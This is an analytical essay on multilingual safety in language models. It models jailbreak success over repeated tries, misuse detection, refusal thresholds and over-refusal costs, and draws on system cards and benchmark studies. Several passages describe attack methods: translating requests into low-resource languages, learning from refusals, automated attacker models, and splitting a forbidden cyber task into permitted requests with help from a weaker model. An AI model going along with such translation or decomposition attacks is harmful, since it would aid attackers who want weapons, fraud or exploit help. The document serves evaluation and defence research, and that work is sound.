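Treating repeated tries as independent overestimates an attacker's chances if safety failures cluster on the same requests. After US export controls prompted by one jailbreak technique, Anthropic added a classifier to Claude Fable 5 that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. If the figure is exactly 99%, each try might have a 1% chance of success, so at least one of 400 tries would almost certainly get through. Alternatively, the technique might always work for one task in 100 and never for the rest, so an attacker with a particular task in mind would have a 1% chance however many times they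 tried. The truth probably lies between these extremes, as it did for GPT-4 in nine languages, where failures clustered on the same requests.

The formula can also underestimate an attacker, because people learn from refusals. An attacker who sees which part of a request triggered the refusal can change that part, so the tenth try may have a much better chance than the first. Once a method works, the attacker can reuse or publish it, and p may be close to 100% for anyone who has read about it.

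The developer can learn from failed tries too. Suppose the developer hosts the model, each try has a chance d of getting the attacker's account closed, and the attacker can't open another. With no other limit on the number of tries:

Chance of success before the account closes = p / (p + d − pd)

If p is 1% and d is 10%, the attacker succeeds only about 9% of the time. Detection that misses nine out of ten tries would still stop this attacker more often than cutting p to 0.1% and allowing 400 tries.

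*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a detection method that Anthropic uses. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess whether the conversation involved a harmful request. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false-positive rate was 1%.

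An attacker with a 1% chance of success per try would have about a 1.3% chance of ever succeeding if Anthropic closed an account at its first flag and each try was a separate conversation with a 78% chance of being caught. But the chance of being flagged also grows with each conversation for innocent people. At a false-positive rate of 1%, someone who had 100 harmless conversations would have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once if the errors were independent. Closing accounts automatically would therefore punish many ordinary users, and the assessment instead includes a priority score for human review. The published rates are not broken down by language, and detection could be weaker in Khmer than in English for the same reasons that refusal is.

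### Self-harm advice and weapons help

Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests for ways to hide self-injury and 1,000 for help with a weapon. The table compares the outcomes at different unsafe-response rates, assuming the requests are independent.

| Unsafe-response rate | Self-harm: expected number of harmful answers | Weapons: chance of at least one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | Over 99.9% |
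| 1% | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 10% |

With self-harm advice, the person asking is the one at risk, and each harmful answer may hurt a different person. Cutting the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 1% spares about ten people per thousand requests, so every improvement is worth having, in every language. With weapons help, one useful answer may be enough for a catastrophe, and the person who gets it can pass it on. Halving the rate then achieves almost nothing, and the developer gets a real benefit only by reaching very low rates.

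A 1% rate of harmful answers about self-harm is still not acceptable. People in distress often come back to a chatbot many times, and someone who asked 20 times would have an 18% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The repeated-tries formula applies to this person as much as to an attacker, even though they aren't trying to defeat the model's safeguards.

Treating a single weapons success as decisive also has limits, because building a weapon usually takes more than one answer. If an attacker needs five harmful answers and has 400 independent tries with a 1% chance each, the chance of getting all five is about 37%, compared with 98% for getting at least one. But an attacker who already has most of the information might need only one answer, so a cautious developer would plan for that case.

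Fraud falls between self-harm and weapons. A single harmful answer can do a lot of damage, because a fraudster can send one convincing letter to thousands of people, but the harm still grows if a second fraudster gets a letter from the model.

A single limit for all harmful requests in a language would be too strict for some harms or too lax for others. A developer could instead limit how often the model gives self-harm advice in each language, and limit the chance that an attacker with a stated budget, who can use any language, gets help with weapons.

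### Closing a gap that attackers don't need

The weakest-link argument is that a system is only as secure as its most vulnerable point, so strengthening any other point does little to stop an attacker. This can be a reason not to spend security money on making a model safer in more languages. If an English jailbreak prompt works better than translating a request into Zulu, attackers can use the English prompt, and making the model safer in Zulu will barely hinder them.

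Suppose an English jailbreak succeeds on 60% of harmful requests, and asking directly in Zulu succeeds on 50%. If better safety training cuts the Zulu rate to 2%, it does almost nothing to stop an attacker who uses only the most effective method, since the English jailbreak still works. But it greatly reduces how often Zulu speakers get harmful answers when they make such requests in their own language.

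If the two methods fail independently, an attacker who tries both has about a 61% chance of at least one success, down from 80%. If every request that works in Zulu also works with the English prompt, the chance stays at 60%. The developer's gain in security therefore depends on how often the same requests succeed with both methods, which few studies measure.

The argument also depends on English being the weaker point, which varies between models. The optimised prompt that Atil and colleagues tested worked in English 99.5% of the time on Qwen2.5-14B and never on Claude Sonnet 4. In the invented example, if the developer had first cut the English jailbreak's success rate to 1%, Zulu would have become the best route, at 50%. A language gap that adds little risk today may become the main vulnerability once the developer fixes the others.

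One reply to the weakest-link argument is that methods that are easy to find and use matter even when better ones exist. Many people who would put a request through a translation tool wouldn't spend a week developing a jailbreak. If 990 of 1,000 would-be attackers try only translation, fixing the model's safety failures in Zulu stops most of them, even though the other ten can still get through.

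This reply was weaker in 2023, when a person could copy a working English jailbreak prompt from a public website about as easily as they could use Google Translate. It is stronger for models that resist published prompts, because the remaining English attacks take skill and time. It also fits fraud and harassment better than weapons, since people who make little effort to get an answer are probably less able to build anything dangerous with it.

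Qi and colleagues warn that a developer preoccupied with strong attackers might neglect easy measures that would reduce accidents even though a determined attacker could bypass them. Safety training in a low-resource language can be one such measure. The researchers recommend judging defences separately against accidents and attacks, so that developers don't overlook a defence that helps ordinary users just because it fails against attackers.

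Liability may depend on a similar distinction. In the United States, they say, a company that had no safeguards could be liable for the harm its model caused. If the company followed best practice and a user deliberately bypassed the safeguards, that might break the legal link between the company and the harm. By that reasoning, a developer would find it harder to blame a user who simply asked a question in Swahili, because that user did not bypass any safeguards. This is only an analogy, and the law in this area is unsettled.

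### Two standards in Anthropic's system card

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, uses both kinds of standard. It reports average rates for a broad range of harms in seven languages. For cyberattacks, it reports how well the model's safeguards withstand people and programs trying to defeat them. Anthropic announced a newer version in November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the figures below are for the previous one.

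The first set of tests covers 16 policy areas. The table gives the pooled results for all seven languages as percentages, with Anthropic's harmless-response rates converted into unsafe-response rates. The "API" columns give results without a system prompt, and the Claude.ai columns give results with that product's system prompt.

| Subject | Unsafe answers: API | Unsafe answers: Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused: API | Harmless requests refused: Claude.ai |
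|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 policy areas | 5.33 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Child safety | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Disordered eating | 4.31 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |

The system prompt cut unsafe answers by more than 90% and raised over-refusal only slightly. The rates differ greatly by subject, though this may reflect how hard the prompts are as well as how much risk Anthropic tolerates. Anthropic compares the results with those of its earlier models and doesn't set a maximum rate for any subject.

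Many of the unsafe answers were probably mild. Anthropic says its grading is deliberately conservative and attributes most of the difference between this model and Claude Opus 5 to questions about illegal substances. In one case, the model refused to give a dose for injection but explained how to make the injection safer. The graders often counted such answers as harmful, even ones that discouraged drug use.

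The model did worse in longer conversations. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% of cases (±14 percentage points) without a system prompt, and in 94% (±7 points) on Claude.ai. Reviewers objected not only to dangerous instructions but also to the model acknowledging that self-harm can bring relief. Even so, a developer who looked only at the 0.70% rate for single requests would badly underestimate how often the model handles this subject poorly.

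Anthropic doesn't report separate results for the seven languages, three of which are medium-resource (Arabic, Hindi and Korean) and four high-resource. If each language had the same number of prompts, the pooled rate of 5.33% could come from a 37% rate in one language and zero in the other six. The same calculation for Claude.ai gives a maximum of 3.3% in any one language. Such an extreme split is unlikely, but a company building a service for Hindi speakers can't rule it out from the published figures.

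Anthropic also runs a fixed test for cyberattacks, and Fable 5.1's safeguards flagged essentially all of the harmful examples in it. A near-perfect score on a fixed list is weak evidence of robustness against attackers who can write new requests, so Anthropic has another language model attack Fable 5.1. The attacking model has goals such as encrypting a victim's files, and an automated check confirms whether it achieved them. It can make 400 calls to Fable 5.1, is told when the safeguards block a request, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. In these tests, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

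An attack may take many of the 400 calls, and the attacker learns from each one that is blocked, so the calls are not 400 independent tries. If one complete attempt took 20 calls, the attacker would have 20 attempts, and a 1% chance of success per attempt would give about an 18% chance of at least one success. The formula shows how quickly small rates add up, but it can't predict the result of this test.

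Outside companies also tested the safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, its testers split a forbidden task into smaller requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of those ended in a working exploit, but only after a weaker model had supplied critical steps. Anthropic treats these four sessions as much less serious than they might seem under a strict pass-or-fail standard, because each method was specific to its task and took a lot of manual work.

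That judgement follows from the four axes on which Anthropic rates the severity of a jailbreak:

- Capability gain, or how far the method takes attackers beyond what they could already do.
- Breadth, or how many different harmful tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation, or how much human effort it takes to turn the method into an attack.
- Discoverability, or how easily an attacker can obtain it.

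A critical-severity jailbreak would score highly on all four, and Anthropic found no evidence of one for Fable 5.1. This category is closer to an acceptability standard than anything in the tests of average rates, because it describes the most serious kind of failure.

Anthropic designed the axes for cyberattacks, but they also suit language gaps. If a model's safeguards were weak throughout a language, the gap would be broad, because an attacker could translate almost any request. It would be easy to discover, since researchers publish lists of weak languages and anyone can try a few. Turning it into an attack might take little more than translating the answer back. The capability gain would depend on how well the model works in that language. The gain was probably small for GPT-4 in Hmong, but it would be much larger for a model that writes good code whatever language the user writes in.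 By this reasoning, a language gap could become critical as a model's language skills improve, even if its refusal rate never changed.

The system card doesn't specify which languages the cyber tests used, so the results don't show whether an attacker would do better in Hindi or Swahili. An evaluator could test this by giving the attacking model a translation tool and the same 400 calls.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that penalises more severe content more heavily. That reward affects how the model answers everyone, whereas Anthropic's axes rate an attack after someone has found it. Neither sets an acceptable error rate for a particular language. A model trained with the right penalties on English examples could still handle severe content poorly in Yoruba.

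Anthropic also tolerates more false alarms where it is more worried about attacks. For cybersecurity, it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 and accepted that the safeguards would block some harmless work. It did the same for Claude Opus 5.5 later that month, calling the wider margin temporary. These margins can shrink as detection improves. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% while continuing to bar areas such as virology and toxicology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, and that Anthropic describes its safeguards as equally strong.

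Anthropic measured the 0.34% over-refusal rate on Claude.ai without the extra safeguards it adds in production, so the figure leaves out blocks of this kind. People who use the finished product for security or biology work may therefore have harmless requests refused much more often.

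## What over-refusal costs legitimate multilingual users

A developer can lower a model's unsafe-response rate in any language by making it refuse more often, but some of the extra refusals will be for harmless requests. These may come from a nurse asking what dose of a painkiller is dangerous, or a volunteer moderator who wants help rewording an abusive post. The right level of caution depends on how likely a request is to be harmful, and on how much harm is done by refusing a legitimate user compared with helping a malicious one.

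### The refusal threshold

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, c the cost of refusing a legitimate request, and h the harm of answering a harmful one. Answering has an expected cost of p × h, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c. Refusing is therefore better when:

p × h > (1 − p) × c, which means p > c / (c + h)

If answering a harmful request does 9 times as much damage as refusing a legitimate one, the model should refuse when the chance that a request is harmful is above 10%. The threshold falls to 1% if answering does 99 times as much damage, and to about one in a million if it does a million times as much.

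A bare refusal leaves a person who asks how to hide self-injury without support, yet the formula treats refusing a harmful request as harmless. It also allows only a full answer or a refusal, a choice that *OR-Bench* (2024), a test of over-refusal with 80,000 prompts, calls "a false binary".

Allowing partial answers changes the thresholds. Suppose c is 1 and h is 99, and that a legitimate user loses 0.2 by getting a partial answer, while a malicious user can do 10 units of harm with one. A full answer is best when the chance of harm is below about 0.2%, a partial answer between 0.2% and 7.4%, and a refusal above that. Without the partial answer, the model would refuse everything above 1%. Users whose requests fall between 0.2% and 1% are worse off, because they would otherwise get a full answer.

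A refusal hurts the user less if it points to something useful. In the joint exercise by government AI institutes, Vij and colleagues found that refusals in most languages generally included reasons or ethical alternatives.

### How each framing fills in the numbers

Under the robustness framing, a developer estimates p, h and c from real use. Here p is the share of similar requests from ordinary speakers that are harmful, h is the average harm those requests do, and c is the loss to a legitimate user who is refused. That loss can vary by language. An English speaker whose health question is refused can find the answer on many websites, while a Khmer speaker may have nowhere else to look.

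Under the security framing, h is the harm a capable attacker could do with the answer, and p has to allow for attackers who know where the model is weak. In the earlier Khmer example, the harmful share of requests rose from 0.1% to about 9% when attackers arrived. With a threshold of 1%, a developer who considered only ordinary use would answer a typical Khmer request, while one who expected attackers to switch to Khmer would refuse it.

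But if the model started refusing everything in Khmer, attackers would try another language, and p would fall back towards 0.1%. Nearly all the refusals would then affect people who write in Khmer because it is their language.

### Whether the language of a request is evidence of attack

Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and that harmful requests are ten times as likely as legitimate ones to be in Amharic. The table shows how a million requests might divide.

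| | Amharic | Other languages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |

About 1 in 100 Amharic requests is harmful, ten times the overall rate. The language is therefore evidence of harm, but far too weak to act on alone. Blocking all Amharic requests would stop about 100 legitimate requests for each harmful one, and 99% of harmful requests would still get through in other languages.

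Under the threshold formula, blocking Amharic is worthwhile only if h is more than about 100 times c. If h is more than about 1,000 times c, the formula also justifies refusing requests in every language, because about 1 in 1,000 of them is harmful. Language alone can therefore justify singling out Amharic only when h is between about 100 and 1,000 times c. For more dangerous requests, the developer needs to know what each request is about.

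The factor of ten is also invented, and developers have published no figures from which to estimate a real one. The real factor depends on the model's weakness in Amharic. If the model refused as reliably in Amharic as in English, attackers would have little reason to prefer Amharic, and the factor would fall towards one. A developer who treats Amharic as suspicious is therefore penalizing its speakers for a gap in the safety training.

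Switching languages after a refusal is stronger evidence of an attack than the language itself, but legitimate users can have good reasons to switch. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o mini to rewrite hateful English posts without the hate. It wrongly refused 11.78% of the time. When they translated the posts into Chinese, had the model rewrite them and translated the results back, the rate fell to 1.09%. Anyone who used this workaround would be choosing a language to avoid a refusal, as an attacker does, but with the aim of making a post less abusive.

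### Catastrophic harm and fairness

A security researcher could reply that refusing 100 legitimate requests for each harmful one is acceptable when the harm is large enough. If an answer could help someone start a pandemic, a developer might reasonably turn away thousands of virology students to stop one attacker. Anthropic applies the same reasoning when it accepts more false alarms in cybersecurity than in most other areas.

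This is a good argument for strictness about virology in every language. It supports extra strictness in Amharic if the safeguards there are worse at telling students from attackers. Suppose that 2 of every 1,000 virology questions are harmful in both English and Amharic, and that the model refuses any question with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. In English, a classifier flags 20 questions, including both harmful ones, so the model refuses those 20 and answers the rest. In Amharic, the classifier can't tell the questions apart, so each has a 0.2% chance of being harmful and the model refuses all 1,000. With the same threshold, the model turns away 18 legitimate users in English and 998 in Amharic.

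The formula is open to a fairness objection because it adds up harms without regard to who bears them. Everyone benefits from a lower risk of a pandemic, but Amharic speakers bear nearly all the extra refusals, just for writing in their own language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a "double inequity" in automated moderation: speakers of poorly served languages are more likely both to have harmless messages blocked and to go unprotected. The paper warns that making a system more sensitive in such a language, without data that distinguish harm from ordinary speech, silences more of its speakers.

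One study tested five open moderation systems in 11 languages on hateful statements that contain no slurs and on harmless statements that resemble hate, such as posts that quote abuse to criticise it. One system, PolyGuard, flagged 69.0% of the harmless Arabic statements, its highest rate in any language. It also missed 15.9% of the hateful Arabic statements, compared with less than 6% in every other language except Hindi written in Latin script.

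The evidence that PolyGuard under-protects Arabic speakers is stronger than the evidence that it wrongly flags them most often, because its rates of wrongful flagging varied across the 11 languages no more than chance would produce. PolyGuard is also built to judge requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. All three authors have ties to a company that develops moderation systems, though they didn't test the company's products.

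A developer who accepts the fairness objection could limit the difference in over-refusal rates between languages. As with gaps in safety, the developer could meet the limit by making English worse, in this case by refusing more legitimate English requests, but better Amharic training data for the classifier would reduce the difference without making anyone worse off.

### Stricter checks on dangerous subjects

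A developer can also apply the strictest checks only to the most dangerous subjects. Suppose that one of the 10 harmful Amharic requests in the table is about chemical weapons, and that five of the 999 legitimate ones are about related chemistry. Refusing only these six would stop the most dangerous request while turning away five legitimate ones instead of 999. The other nine harmful requests might involve insults or petty fraud, and ordinary safety training would have to deal with them.

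This approach suits what models can do in low-resource languages. The coarse harm signal that Balani and Panda found in Amharic may be enough for a model to recognise that a question is about nerve agents, even if it doesn't show why somebody is asking.

The system could then translate the few requests it has flagged into English for a second check, ask the user what the information is for, or give a partial answer. An attacker can lie about the purpose, so asking is more useful for moderate harms than for catastrophic ones. Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to human reviewers who speak the language. That is practical for a social media post that can wait an hour, but less so for a chatbot whose user expects an answer in seconds.

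### A precedent: Arabic posts on Facebook

Social media companies faced a similar problem before chatbot developers did. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to review its conduct during the May 2021 crisis in Israel and Palestine. BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by its decisions, and analysed Arabic and Hebrew cases handled by human reviewers and automated systems. The results appear in *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, 2022).

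BSR's review for Meta found that "Arabic content had greater over-enforcement", according to Engadget's *Facebook violated Palestinians' right to free expression, says report commissioned by Meta*. Meta's systems detected possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate than in Hebrew, and Meta had a tool for detecting hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. The higher detection rate alone doesn't show unfairness, because more of the Arabic posts may have broken the rules. But BSR also found that Meta had removed posts by mistake, and that its systems and moderators were less accurate in Palestinian Arabic.

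Some of the errors came from treating Arabic as a single language. According to the review, quoted in The Intercept (2022), Meta may not have sent posts to reviewers who understood the dialect. Other errors came from matching names. Free Speech Project's *Report finds Facebook censored Free Speech rights of Palestinian users* recounts that one worker added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags because the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade was a designated terrorist organisation. Al-Aqsa is also a mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam, and the block hid the hashtag from everyone's search results.

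When Meta wrongly removed users' posts, those users also received "false" strikes, which made their later posts less visible. Automatically closing chatbot accounts after repeated flags could similarly harm users whose messages were wrongly flagged.

BSR found no intentional bias and linked the imbalance to Meta's policies on terrorist organisations. The security framing could produce the same result in a chatbot if a developer worried about a grave harm builds a detector for the language it associates with that harm. Most of the detector's mistakes would then affect speakers of that language.

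BSR made 21 recommendations. According to Lawfare, Meta agreed to carry out ten in full and four in part, said it was assessing six, and declined one. Two years later, in a joint letter published in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), civil society groups still called Meta's response insufficient.

### Over-refusal in medical and borderline questions

Recent models seldom refuse ordinary medical questions in any language researchers have tested. *HealMed* (2026) is a set of medical questions in nine languages, and two medical experts checked every translation. The study collected 400 open-ended answers per language from each of four models and counted an answer as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no useful information.

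GPT-4o refused none of the questions in English, six in Swahili (1.5%) and eight in Zulu (2%). These two languages account for 14 of the model's 16 refusals, which is unlikely to be chance. The newer models almost never refused. Out of 3,600 answers each, GPT-5.4 refused twice, o4-mini once and Gemini 3 Flash never, and none of these refusals was in Swahili or Zulu.

Harmless questions that sound dangerous are a harder test, and some models over-refuse them most in English. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces MORBench, a set of 8,400 such prompts in seven languages, none low-resource. A language model wrote harmful prompts and then rewrote them as harmless ones, and the researchers kept those that seemed most likely to cause a refusal. One prompt asked for a humorous picture of a politician that respected the politician's rights,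 and Llama 2 refused it as disrespectful.

The table gives the percentage of MORBench prompts that three sizes of Llama 2, a model from 2023, refused.

| Model | English | Chinese | Japanese | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61 | 6 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 33 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The English results are evidence against Pan and colleagues' suggestion that models are more cautious in languages where their safety mechanisms are less robust. Safety training in English seems to have taught Llama 2 to refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and neither behavior carried over fully to other languages. The prompts were generated separately in each language, so differences between them may explain part of the gap. The gap was much smaller for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which refused about 9% of prompts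 in English and 5–7% in Japanese, French and Italian.

Other models are more cautious outside English. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in 12 languages, using native, translated and culturally adapted text. On its vulnerability score, where lower is safer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13.95 in English, 6.97 in Arabic and 5.93 in Thai. It looked about twice as safe in Arabic and Thai, but was also highly oversensitive to harmless prompts in both languages. Ning and colleagues think it may have had too few borderline examples in those languages to learn to tell harmless prompts from harmful ones.

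Their oversensitivity rate averages how often a model picks out a harmless prompt as unsafe in a multiple-choice quiz and how often it refuses such a prompt in conversation. A model that made the first mistake 40% of the time and never made the second would score 20%, the same as a model that made both 20% of the time, even though only the second model would be turning users away.

### False refusals in moderation work

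Moderators of online discussions may have legitimate reasons to give a model hateful text. In their study of the Chinese translation workaround, Im and colleagues gave nine models English posts from three datasets and asked them to remove the toxicity while keeping the meaning. They counted a response as a false refusal if the model declined the task or added unrequested moralising. False refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and dataset.

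They then tested five smaller models on posts in French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Korean. Spanish had the highest false-refusal rates, above 40% for Gemma 2 9B. Chinese had the lowest, down to 0.44% for GPT-4o mini. Im and colleagues suspect that the models often failed to detect the hate in the Chinese posts, which would make the low rate a by-product of weak safety training.

The posts came from a different dataset in each language, so these figures can't show how much language matters. Even within English, Mixtral refused 3.7% of requests from one dataset and 32.5% from another. Differences between datasets could therefore account for much of the gap between Spanish and Chinese.

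### False alarms from guard models

Many products also use a guard model, a separate classifier that checks requests and answers and can block them even when the main model would have responded well. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on prompts based on AI laws and guidelines from 13 jurisdictions, written directly in each language. The simpler prompts come in pairs, one harmful and one harmless, that differ only slightly in wording. In the disguised prompts, harmful requests look like professional enquiries, and harmless ones mention a dangerous subject for a safe purpose. The table gives the percentage of each kind of prompt that five guard models flagged.

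| Guard model | Simple: harmful | Simple: harmless | Disguised: harmful | Disguised: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard-7B | 99 | 6 | 97 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 94 | 27 | 72 | 0 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67 | 22 | 21 | 2 |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 46 | 46 | 47 | 45 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 44 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

A low false-positive rate means little if the guard model rarely flags anything. Qwen3Guard flagged almost none of the harmless disguised prompts, but it also flagged only 4% of the harmful ones. Llama-Guard-3-1B flagged nearly half of both harmful and harmless prompts, so its verdicts were close to random.

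BabelGuard-7B had the best results, but Zhao and colleagues built it themselves and trained it on data made by the same process as the test data. BabelGuard-7B and gpt-oss-safeguard also received the relevant rule with each prompt, while the others did not.

Suppose 1 in 100 questions on a sensitive subject is harmful, and the harmless ones resemble the simple prompts in this test. At the rates in the table, gpt-oss-safeguard would flag about 28 harmless questions for each harmful one it caught, and BabelGuard-7B would flag about six. Most everyday requests look nothing like these prompts, so the false-positive rate over all users would be much lower. The published false-positive rates combine all 13 language settings, none of them low-resource, so we can't tell from them whether Turkish speakers get more false positives than English speakers.

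### Why over-refusal is hard to compare across languages

People often disagree about which requests are harmless, as they did over MSafeTemp. In BabelSafe, human annotators agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time on average. Such disagreement can distort a comparison. In the test data that Sabadin and colleagues used, native speakers labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless French cases as hateful, so a model that flags those cases may be matching French speakers' judgments.

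When samples are small, chance alone can make over-refusal rates look worse in some languages, just as it can with unsafe-response rates. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that, if most languages have a 10% error rate, an evaluator needs about 200 cases per language for an 80% chance of detecting a language with a 20% rate, and about 800 for one with a 15% rate. Dahir's Somali test had 50 harmless prompts.

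Refusal rates also don't count useless answers that aren't refusals. *HealMed* used a language model to score ten models' answers to medical questions on a scale of 1 to 5. The share scoring below 3 was 10.3% in English, 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. Nearly a third of the Zulu answers were partly or wholly in the wrong language. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did about as well in the lower-resource languages as in the others, so the problem was mainly in the eight open models. A Zulu speaker using one of those models may get little help even if it almost never refuses.

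If an evaluator measures only false alarms, a model that understands a language badly can seem to treat its speakers most fairly. In tests by Sabadin and colleagues, the larger of two Qwen3Guard models flagged 19.9% of harmless cases in Hindi written in Latin script, its lowest rate in any language. But it also missed 77.1% of the hateful cases, its highest miss rate in any language.
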